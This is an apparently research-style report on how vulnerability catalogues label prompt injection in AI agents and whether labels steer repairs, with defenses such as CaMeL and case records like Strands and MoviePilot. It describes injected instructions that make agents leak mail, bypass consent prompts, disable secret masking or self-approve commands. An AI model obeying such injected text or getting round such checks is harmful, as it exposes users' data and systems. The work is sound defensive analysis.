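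A Microsoft document suggests how a category can narrow the defenses people consider. Microsoft compared a toolkit for governing AI agents with OWASP's list of risks. For prompt injection, it credited the toolkit with matching suspicious patterns, decoding disguised text and scanning tools. It rated the coverage "Partial" because pattern matching can't recognize meaning. Elsewhere, it judged the toolkit strongest at securing tools and controlling privileges. Those controls would also limit what an injected instruction could do, but Microsoft didn't list them as the key mechanism for prompt injection. Someone reading only the prompt injection row would probably conclude that the toolkit needed a better detector. The comparison shows how Microsoft described the defenses, but it may have chosen them for reasons other than OWASP's categories.

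### NIST and ATLAS

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks on AI systems by criteria such as the attacker's goals and access. It separates direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker controls something the model reads. NIST describes defenses against indirect injection that include training, detection, and processing or marking the input, but warns that none gives full protection. It suggests that designers assume an attack is possible and, for example, use several models with different permissions or let models reach untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces.

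ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, is organized more around the stages of an attack than around flaws. In 2025, the mitigations it gave for prompt injection were mainly at the model level: guardrails, guidelines placed around the user's prompt, and training the model to behave safely. ATLAS also had mitigations for agents, such as restricting their tools and requiring human approval, but mostly listed them under techniques in which an attacker uses those tools. An analyst would therefore find both kinds of defense by tracing the whole email attack, but might find only the model-level ones by stopping at the injected message.

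| Document | Category | Main defenses | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427 (version 4.19.1) | Weakness, under command injection | Sanitizing input, prompt construction, training, fine-tuning, guardrails | All five model-level |
| David C | Inherently confusable deputy | Awareness, fixed limits on actions, marking outside text, monitoring | One of four groups architectural, one model-level, two neither |
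| OWASP LLM01:2025 | Prompt injection | Instructions, filters, marking, format checks, least privilege, human approval, testing | Three model-level, three architectural, one neither |
| OWASP LLM01:2026, as Superblocks summarizes it | Prompt injection | Separating input, least privilege, human approval | One model-level, two architectural |
| OWASP LLM03:2026 | Excessive agency | Fewer tools, narrower functions and permissions, policy engine | All architectural |
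| OWASP agent list | Agent goal hijack | Input screening, least privilege, human approval, monitoring | Mixed |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection | Training, detection, input processing, separate permissions, defined interfaces | Three model-level, two architectural |
| ATLAS (2025) | Attack technique | Guardrails, guidelines, safety training | All three model-level |

The counts depend partly on judgment. Sanitizing input, for instance, can mean running a fixed check in ordinary code, as in MITRE's example with CWE numbers, but it is in the model-level column because it tries to keep the model from going wrong and doesn't limit the damage if it does. The counts also don't reflect emphasis. David C considers secure design the most important of the four steps, but it counts the same as the others.

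The categories that describe how much power the system has, "confusable deputy" and "excessive agency", come with the clearest architectural advice. This fits the idea that a category influences which defenses are recommended. But the sample is tiny, and the 2026 prompt injection entry also gives architectural advice, which suggests that a good author can do so under almost any category name.

### Ordinary weaknesses in AI products

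MITRE offers other ways to classify the same failures. In April 2026, it added a view of the catalogue, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, which contains 17 weaknesses. Only four are specific to AI. The other 13, such as missing permission checks, also occur in ordinary software.

One of the 13 is CWE-250, on unnecessary privileges. MITRE now lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for it, so a developer who knows OWASP's term can find CWE's advice on privileges. The view also includes CWE-1426, which covers products that do not properly validate a generative model's output. This would be another defensible label for the email leak, and it suggests checking the assistant's proposed action before the mail service carries it out. The view omits CWE-441, the confused deputy, which is the entry closest to David C's diagnosis, so a developer who starts with the view could easily overlook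 it.

In MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, the CWE team argues that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from common software weaknesses. Some examples under CWE-1427 support this. In one, an attacker's prompt led a program to run arbitrary Python code, and in another, a prompt made a service fetch data from any address the attacker chose. Both attacks used a prompt, but they also depended on the program running or fetching something it should not have. Developers have known how to fix such weaknesses for years, and they can do so while prompt injection itself remains unsolved.

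An assistant that forwards a confidential message may pass every conventional check, because the user is allowed to read the message and send mail. The problem is that the program combines these two abilities and lets a stranger's text influence how it uses them. The label "unnecessary privileges" fits if the assistant only had to summarize mail, but not if it also had to write replies, which requires both abilities.

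The CWE team concedes that it is "still difficult" to tell common AI attacks from the weaknesses behind them. It calls "prompt injection" an attack-oriented term and says much recent research has studied attacks or AI system design. The difficulty is a serious problem for root-cause mapping, which depends on telling attacks from weaknesses. Experts meet regularly to discuss the question and have not settled it, so an analyst with a few minutes per record probably won't either.

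The team also puts less weight on the distinction between instructions and data than many AI researchers do. CWE mostly defines weaknesses by insecure behavior, whether it results from design, code, configuration or data. That makes sense for a catalogue that has to cover every kind of software, but two flaws can behave alike and need different repairs. SQL injection and prompt injection both descend from CWE's general injection class, but only SQL injection has a reliable repair. An analyst could classify both flaws correctly and still mislead a developer about how fixable they are.

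### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

David C recommends two 2025 papers on architectural defenses. In one, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich present a system called CaMeL, which builds the missing separation around the model. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find a project's deadline in Bob's latest email and send it to Alice. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

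1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program with three steps: get the email, extract the deadline, send the deadline to Alice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. To extract the deadline, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which can return an answer but cannot use any tools.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it.
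5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a fixed security policy.

If Bob's email contains hidden instructions to search the inbox for passwords, the quarantined model may try to follow them, but it cannot search the inbox. The instructions also cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email.

That separation alone would not be enough. Suppose the user had asked the assistant to send the deadline to whichever address Bob gave in his email. An attacker who could alter that email might substitute another address, and the program would run exactly as written. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source. The policy can block the outgoing message, or ask the user to confirm it, because the address came from an email and not from the user.

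Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated settings such as an office, a bank and a travel agency. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended system completed. The original version reported 67%, so CaMeL's performance evidently depends on the engineering as well as the idea.

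The guarantee is unusually strong because an attacker who completely controlled the quarantined model still could not make the interpreter break its policy. But someone has to write the policy, and a careless policy could permit the action the attacker wants. Asking the user to confirm every doubtful step would avoid some of these mistakes, until the user got tired of the questions and started approving everything.

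CaMeL also does not ensure that what the assistant writes is true. The hidden instructions could make the quarantined model return the wrong deadline, and Alice would receive it. Some information can also leak indirectly. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for each unread message, whoever runs the website can count the messages. The design also works poorly for some requests. If a user says "do whatever Bob asks in his email", the privileged model can't plan the steps without knowing what Bob asked.

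The original version of CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens as ordinary tool use in the median case. That would matter to a company running millions of requests, although falling prices could make it less important than the lost tasks.

### Six design patterns

The other paper David C recommends is *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's designers. They propose a general rule: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns that follow it to different degrees. Applied to an email assistant, the patterns would work roughly as follows:

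| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What the user would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Summaries of messages |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any mail | Changes of plan in response to a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each message and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free-form comparison of several messages |
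| Dual model | One model has tools but sees only placeholders for untrusted text, while another reads the text without tools | Actions chosen because of what a message says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading any mail, as in CaMeL | Some flexibility and extra computing |
| Context minimization | The system deletes text that the next step does not need | Answers that depend on the deleted text |

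The action selector protects more strongly than a fixed plan because the model never sees the message, so the message cannot influence it. A fixed plan stops a message from adding an action, but the message could still change the wording of a reply that the plan already includes. If the plan is to summarize Bob's email and send the summary to Alice, an attacker might insert a false payment instruction into the summary.

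Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten case studies, including an email and calendar assistant, but did not measure how many tasks each design could complete. They argue from what the designs permit, so CaMeL provides better evidence of how much usefulness an agent loses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can give meaningful guarantees with current models, and they recommend building agents for specific purposes. Following that recommendation is a much bigger change than adding a filter, since it may mean selling a different product.

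The patterns also show why "architectural defense" is too broad to be a complete recommendation. Two developers advised to limit the assistant's privileges might make different changes. One might remove its ability to send mail, while the other might keep that ability but lock the recipients before the model reads anything. Both changes would stop the original leak, but only the second would preserve a feature that customers may have paid for.

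### How well trained resistance works

Model-level defenses have improved, but their results depend heavily on where the model works and how many attempts an attacker gets. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that no attacks succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without those safeguards. With up to 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

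Anthropic has released newer models since, so these figures are a better guide to how resistance changes with repeated attempts than to the current rate. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 attempts. The actual success rate was well below 100% even after 200, so the attempts cannot have been independent with equal chances. In some test scenarios every attempt apparently failed, while in others an attack succeeded quickly. A company would need to know which kind of scenario its product resembled, and it could not learn that from an average rate.

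A persistent attacker could have good odds even against a much better model. If each message had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 messages would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Attackers can easily send more emails and target many users at once. Respan points out that an injected instruction can also survive in an assistant's memory or in a collection of documents it consults, and affect later sessions.

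Tests with a fixed set of attacks can also make a defense look better than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that attackers who adapted to the defense got past all 12 published defenses tested, most of them more than 90% of the time. CaMeL was not one of the 12, and its guarantee rests on an argument about what the interpreter permits rather than on attack tests. That argument can fail, for example if the interpreter has a bug or the policy has a gap, but a developer can check ordinary code for such mistakes more easily than a model's weights.

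CaMeL's 77% is the share of tasks completed, while Anthropic's figures are the share of attacks that succeeded, so the percentages cannot be compared directly. A fair comparison would test both systems with the same tasks, attackers and number of attempts, and would report usefulness as well as security. Without one, the strongest conclusion is that training can make successful attacks much rarer in some settings, and an architectural limit can make particular outcomes impossible wherever the limit holds.

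### What the defenses cost, and why to combine them

Architectural defenses are often unpopular because they remove features. One proposal would reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the person who proposed this acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For example, an assistant couldn't book a meeting that a stranger requested by email. Many of the people who write to a business are strangers, so the rule would remove much of the assistant's value.

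Requiring human approval transfers part of the work back to the user. If the assistant sends 50 messages a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, the user would spend almost 17 minutes a day on approvals and would probably begin to skim them. Asking for approval only for new recipients or messages with attachments would take less time and make each warning more noticeable, though an attacker might then choose an action that needs no approval.

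Model-level defenses have drawbacks too. An overly sensitive filter may block a security team's discussion of prompt injection, and a model trained to distrust instructions in documents may refuse to follow a legitimate recipe or form. But these defenses are usually easier to add to an existing product because users keep the same features and permissions. A vendor with thousands of customers may be able to update the model or filter in days, while a redesign could disrupt how those customers work.

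The best reason to use both kinds of defense is that they protect against different failures. Removing the email assistant's ability to send mail stops it from forwarding private messages, but a hidden instruction could still make it give the user a false summary. Only the model, or something that checks its text, can prevent that. A well-trained model also lets fewer attacks reach the permission checks, so the user has fewer questions to answer.

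Suppose training and filters stop 99 of every 100 injected messages, and the surrounding system blocks 90% of the actions an attacker might want. If the two failures were independent, about one message in 1,000 would achieve its purpose. In practice more would succeed, because attackers would aim for the actions the system doesn't block. But attempts to trigger a completely blocked action would always fail, however good the attackers became.

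A developer with limited time should therefore usually remove or restrict the actions that could do the most damage before trying to improve the model's judgment. This order also makes maintenance easier, because a restriction such as read-only access to a mailbox stays in place when the model changes. A new version of the model may respond differently to the same attack, so MITRE advises developers to repeat their tests whenever they switch models or update a model's weights.

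## AI case records: which labels were given and which fixes followed

A flaw in an AI product gets a CVE identifier and a CWE label only if someone first accepts it as a security vulnerability. This decision can matter more than the choice of CWE label, because it can determine which team handles the report and whether the public sees a record. Public records usually list the product, the label and the fixed version, but they rarely describe what the developers changed.

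### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program spent much of 2025 working out when an AI flaw should get an identifier. In its January minutes, the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey on this question. Its AI working group was still clarifying basic terms, such as the difference between a model and a system. The CVE Board, which oversees the program, had planned a blog post on the group's findings, and it appeared on February 18, according to the CVE Program's February 2025 minutes. The question was apparently still unsettled in October, when the CVE Board (2025) was reviewing a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems, including prompt injection, should receive identifiers. The Board also discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

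The working group told the board that most problems arise in the applications that use AI models, rather than in the models. NVIDIA, the chip maker, similarly considers an individual model "the wrong scope" for a CVE in most cases, because CVE policy requires a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. In one of its examples, an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers. The model is working normally. The weakness is that the application allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail, such as the model's raw scores for each possible next token.

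If identifiers go mainly to applications, the records will mostly reach people who can limit queries and permissions but often cannot retrain the model. The admission rule may therefore favor architectural defenses before anyone chooses a CWE label. NVIDIA's reasoning works well for model theft but is less convincing for prompt injection, which David C traces to how language models process text.

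In Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted service for coding with AI agents, an attacker could run commands in a customer's development environment if the agent repeated crafted content back to the user. Amazon named five models with which this could happen, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, but listed only Kiro Web as an affected product. If another company's application handled the same models' output in the same way, its developers would have no record covering their own product.

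Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that traditional classifications assume a clear root cause, reproducible steps, affected versions and a vendor responsible for the fix. An AI failure may lack any of these, since the fault could be in the model's weights, the data, the tools or the hosting configuration. Zafran is a security company and has an interest in emphasizing gaps in the CVE system, but the Kiro case supports its point.

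### Where a report goes

OpenAI's CVE policy (2025) covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems, software or data. OpenAI's security team investigates these flaws. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate safety channels.

OpenAI first sorts reports largely by harm, while MITRE asks analysts to label the cause. For example, if hidden instructions made an email assistant forward private messages, OpenAI would probably count this as a security flaw because it compromises confidentiality. If hidden instructions only made the assistant write something offensive, the report would probably go to a safety channel, even though the model made the same mistake of following them.

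In this documented example from OpenAI, a report's category determines which team receives it, and each team may prefer the fixes it controls. OpenAI does not publish which fixes each team makes in response, so nobody outside the company can check whether this happens.

The division may not be strict, since OpenAI changed both the product and the model's behavior in response to concerns about ChatGPT's answers on personal challenges. Air Canada's chatbot hallucinated a refund policy, an error that would get neither a CVE identifier nor a CWE label under a policy like OpenAI's.

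Even an accepted security flaw may never appear in the CVE list. OpenAI generally does not assign CVE identifiers to flaws on its own servers, whereas Microsoft and Amazon published CVE records for Copilot and Kiro Web even though customers had nothing to install. The number of records from each company is therefore a poor measure of whose products are safer.

OpenAI also excludes misconfigurations and "defense-in-depth fixes", which add a further layer of protection. Removing a permission the assistant does not need could easily count as such a fix. If so, a study based on CVE records would miss some architectural defenses, especially at companies that removed permissions before anyone found a way to exploit them.

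*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Prompt injection was in scope for 71%, adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model) for 80%, and model extraction for 90%. The last three percentages probably refer only to policies that mention the problem, since only about 48 vendors explicitly addressed AI security.

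Even vendors that have considered prompt injection therefore disagree about whether it belongs in a security program. The quotation in the paper's title suggests one reason. A vendor that regards a risk as inherent to a feature can treat an attack as abuse of a product that works as designed, and may see nothing to fix. An engineer who labeled the same behavior "excessive agency" would have a reason to reconsider the feature.

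### How two slips distort a small count

Public trackers that reproduce MITRE's entry for CWE-1427, the weakness category for prompt injection, listed 19 vulnerabilities in mid-October 2026 and 32 by early December. Both counts are very low for the flaw at the top of OWASP's list. Some well-known cases, including the Copilot flaw, are missing because they have other labels, and at least two of the 32 are almost certainly mislabeled.

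One record describes a flaw in an installer from Johnson Controls, which makes building-control equipment. The company's description combines the title of CWE-1427, which refers to language models, with "Search Order Hijacking", an attack in which a program searches several folders for a file and finds the attacker's version first. Nothing else in the description mentions a language model. The usual entry for such flaws is CWE-427, "uncontrolled search path element". *NIST's CVE-2026-21661* shows that Johnson Controls used that entry for another flaw the same year. Somebody probably chose the wrong entry because the two numbers differ by one digit.

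IBM seems to have made the same mistake in December, when it used CWE-1427 for a flaw in IBM i, an operating system for business servers. An imprecise call to a software library could let a user run code as an administrator. *IBM's Security Bulletin* describes an almost identical flaw and labels it CWE-427.

These two errors make up 6% of the records on this list and two of the ten most recent, though they would hardly matter among the thousands of records for cross-site scripting. Six of the ten most recent records are rated "high" severity, compared with four of eight when the errors are removed. An analyst who used the list to study prompt injection would overestimate how severe the recent cases were, and might conclude that the problem had spread to building controls.

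The typing errors also provide a small natural experiment on whether labels affect fixes, because they change the label for reasons unrelated to the flaw, the company's budget or its customers. IBM issued patches for four versions of IBM i. Its description of the flaw concerns a library call, so the patches are very unlikely to filter prompts, and the wrong label evidently did not determine the repair.

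This is weaker evidence about plausible labels. An engineer who understood the flaw would ignore an obviously absurd category, and IBM may have written the patches before anyone entered the CWE number. A wrong label could have more influence on people who know the flaw only from its record. For example, a company that automatically assigned tickets by CWE number might send IBM's patch to its AI team.

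### Labels and fixes in nine cases

Of 25 CWE-1427 records published between February 2025 and December 2026, 18 list a fixed version or report that the vendor has repaired the flaw. None of the 25 summaries explains what the developers changed. The table covers eight of these cases and the Copilot flaw. They are hand-picked, so they show possible outcomes but not how common those outcomes are. Some judgments in the last column are inferences from the description of the flaw.

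| Case | CWE label | Published fix | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: a crafted email could expose a user's data | CWE-77, later CWE-74 | Microsoft repaired its service | Unclear |
| GitLab, 2025: prompt injection could reveal a private issue | CWE-1427 | New versions | Unclear |
| GitLab, 2026: a user could add instructions for an AI agent and run commands in other people's names | CWE-1427 | New versions | Unclear, perhaps model-level |
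| Eclipse Theia: files in a project could replace the AI's instructions | CWE-829 and CWE-1427 | Version 1.71.0 | Unclear |
| Amazon Strands, August 2026: a prompt could bypass human consent | CWE-1427 | Version 0.8.5 | Probably a local patch |
| Amazon Strands, October 2026: a prompt could turn off the masking of secrets | CWE-1427 | Version 0.8.6, and users should replace exposed credentials | Unclear |
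| Vibe-Trading: hidden instructions could run commands with full system privileges | CWE-1427 | Version 0.1.7 | Unclear |
| MCP Calculate Server: the program could run a mathematical expression as code | CWE-94 and CWE-1427 | Version 0.1.1 | Probably a local patch |
| Amazon Kiro Web: content repeated by an agent could run commands | CWE-78 and CWE-1427 | Amazon repaired its service | Unclear |

We can learn the most about a repair from the two cases involving Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for AI agents. One tool runs Python code and normally asks a person for permission first, but a crafted prompt could make the agent call it through a second tool with a setting that skipped the permission request. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5. Two months later, it disclosed that a prompt could turn off another tool's safeguard for hiding passwords and keys. That flaw had been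 in the package since version 0.1.0.

After the August repair, prompts could evidently still disable another safeguard in the package, so the repair was probably a local patch. A broader redesign could have kept all safeguard settings in ordinary code that the model cannot influence. CWE-1427 does not recommend this, so the repair is consistent with a label narrowing a fix. But Amazon may have wanted to release a patch quickly for a flaw it rated critical. The repair could also have been more general than it looks if the second safeguard worked in a completely different way.

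GitLab's 2026 case comes closest to matching the label's advice with the fix. GitLab attributed the flaw to how it assembled the context for an AI conversation. If its engineers changed that process, they did roughly what MITRE recommends, which is to separate user input from the developer's instructions. However, GitLab's description closely follows the title of CWE-1427, so the wording may come from the label and be weak evidence of what GitLab changed. A correct diagnosis could also have led to both the label and the repair.

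The AI label adds very little for MCP Calculate Server. The program evaluated mathematical expressions with a Python function that runs text as code, so an attacker could submit code instead of a sum, whether or not a language model was involved. CWE-94, the entry for code injection, describes this flaw accurately, and a programmer could fix it by using a parser that accepts only mathematics. Someone who started from CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, might waste time on the prompt.

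### When the description disagrees with the label

In several records, the description implies a different fix from the label. VulnCheck, a security company that issues CVE records, reports that Vibe-Trading passed commands from the model straight to the computer "with no allow-list or approval step". Both missing protections, an allow-list (a fixed list of permitted actions) and an approval step, are architectural. VulnCheck nevertheless chose CWE-1427, whose advice mostly concerns the prompt and the model. An automated system that read only the label would therefore miss the changes a developer could infer from the whole record.

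VulnCheck described LangAlpha, another agent program, in almost the same terms as Vibe-Trading and gave it the same label. The Vibe-Trading record lists a fixed version, but the LangAlpha record, published in October 2026, does not. The shared label cannot explain this difference, but the number of people maintaining each project or when they learned of the flaw might.

A third program, MoviePilot, already checked commands against a list of dangerous ones. But the model could bypass this check by marking a command as confirmed, so an attacker only had to tell it to do that. As in the Strands consent case, the developers had built an architectural defense that the model could turn off. Approval limits what a model can do only if the model cannot approve its own actions. A developer would find that problem more directly from a label for missing authorization than from one for unsafe prompts.

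The nnU-Net case has the same mismatch. nnU-Net is an image analysis tool whose developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could write a report, and its text went directly into the agent's prompt. The agent could run commands, comment on the report and change its labels. The developers could have cleaned the text, restricted who could start the agent, or reduced what the agent was allowed to do. Each fix would address something in the description, but only the first follows naturally from the label CWE-1427. The project fixed the flaw in version 2.4.1, but the CVE summary does not specify how.

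### Similar flaws with different labels

Comparing similar flaws that received different labels is a better test. MITRE's entry covers a 2025 flaw in Windsurf, an AI code editor, that let attackers hide instructions in a file name. Eclipse Theia, another programming environment, had nearly the same problem in 2026 with file and folder names. Tenable, a security company, labelled the Windsurf flaw only CWE-1427. The Eclipse Foundation, which publishes Theia, labelled the Theia flaw both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, which covers including functionality from an untrusted source.

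The second label suggests a broader fix. A developer who thinks only about unsafe prompts might mark file names as data, while one who thinks about untrusted sources might add an architectural defense, turning off some AI features until the user has decided to trust the project. Theia's flaw was dangerous partly because such features were available in untrusted projects, where attackers could use them to leak data or run commands.

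Eclipse fixed the flaw in version 1.71.0, along with the one involving files that replaced the AI's instructions. Both flaws had the same two labels and could lead to the same attacks, so one restriction might have stopped both, but it is unclear from the summaries whether Eclipse added one. Tenable's record for Windsurf lists no fixed version. This comparison shows only that the vendor's own record had a fuller diagnosis and a fix. That difference may be due to who wrote the record, not the extra label.

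The same label can also recur at one company. GitLab's two flaws became public 20 months apart, and the second affected only versions from 19.1 onward, so it probably arrived with newer code. Whatever the first repair was, it may have worked where GitLab applied it, but it did not prevent a similar weakness elsewhere in the product, which makes it remediation rather than prevention in Summers's terms.

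### Whether the label came first

The Kiro Web flaw affected versions up to October 30, 2026. Amazon reserved the CVE identifier on November 24 and published the record, with its two CWE labels, the next day. The public labels came more than three weeks after the last affected version, too late to guide the repair, though Amazon may have used similar labels internally.

Outside security companies issued 8 of the 25 records, sometimes long after the flaw became public. VulnCheck labelled the Vibe-Trading flaw 84 days after disclosure. For Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents, the delay was 166 days. In such cases, the label mainly reflects how an outsider interpreted the flaw.

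It is harder to tell whether the label influenced the fix in GitLab's first case. GitLab reserved the identifier in April 2024, more than two months before MITRE received the main submission for CWE-1427, so it knew about the flaw before the catalogue had an entry for it. But it published the record in February 2025, when the entry already existed. Its engineers could have consulted the entry before finishing the repair, or GitLab could have added the label when it wrote the record.

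The label may have come before the fix in one other case. VulDB, a vulnerability database, has a record of a flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI agent. The record links to a user's submission that already had the CWE-1427 label. VulDB also added CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. The submission concerned version 1.17.8, while VulDB lists versions 2.0 to 2.52.0 as affected and version 2.53.0 as fixed. If the developer saw the CWE-1427 label before writing the patch, it could have influenced the repair.

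These dates apply only to public records. OpenAI often reserves an identifier after confirming a flaw and starting work on the fix, and by then a security team will usually have described the problem in its own terms. Someone may have labeled an internal ticket "prompt injection" or "access control" on the first day, but the public records do not include those tickets.

### What a larger study would need

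In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) analyzed CVE records from 2021 to 2025 on a much larger scale. AI agents sorted the records into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI, with some agents proposing classifications and others criticizing them. This sorting could help researchers find cases that CWE-1427 misses. But the categories describe what went wrong, so researchers would still have to classify the fixes.

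For open-source products, assessors who had not seen the CWE labels could read the code and decide whether each patch changed the prompt, limited what the agent could do, or corrected a single check. VulDB's record for DeepSeek-Reasonix links to the patch, as does GitHub's record for Lavish, an editor with a flaw that let a malicious website send instructions to an AI agent. Lavish would be a useful case because its record has four labels, including missing authentication and failure to check where a request came from. Either label suggests blocking the website's request before the agent receives any text.

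The main obstacle is the small number of cases. A study as large as the experiment proposed earlier would need about 93 cases per label, and CWE-1427 had only 32 records. At the pace of October and November 2026, reaching 93 would take nearly eight more months, and many of those records would concern products whose code is private. Researchers could reach that number sooner by including prompt injections filed under other labels, which they would need for the comparison anyway. They would also have to record who chose each label and when.
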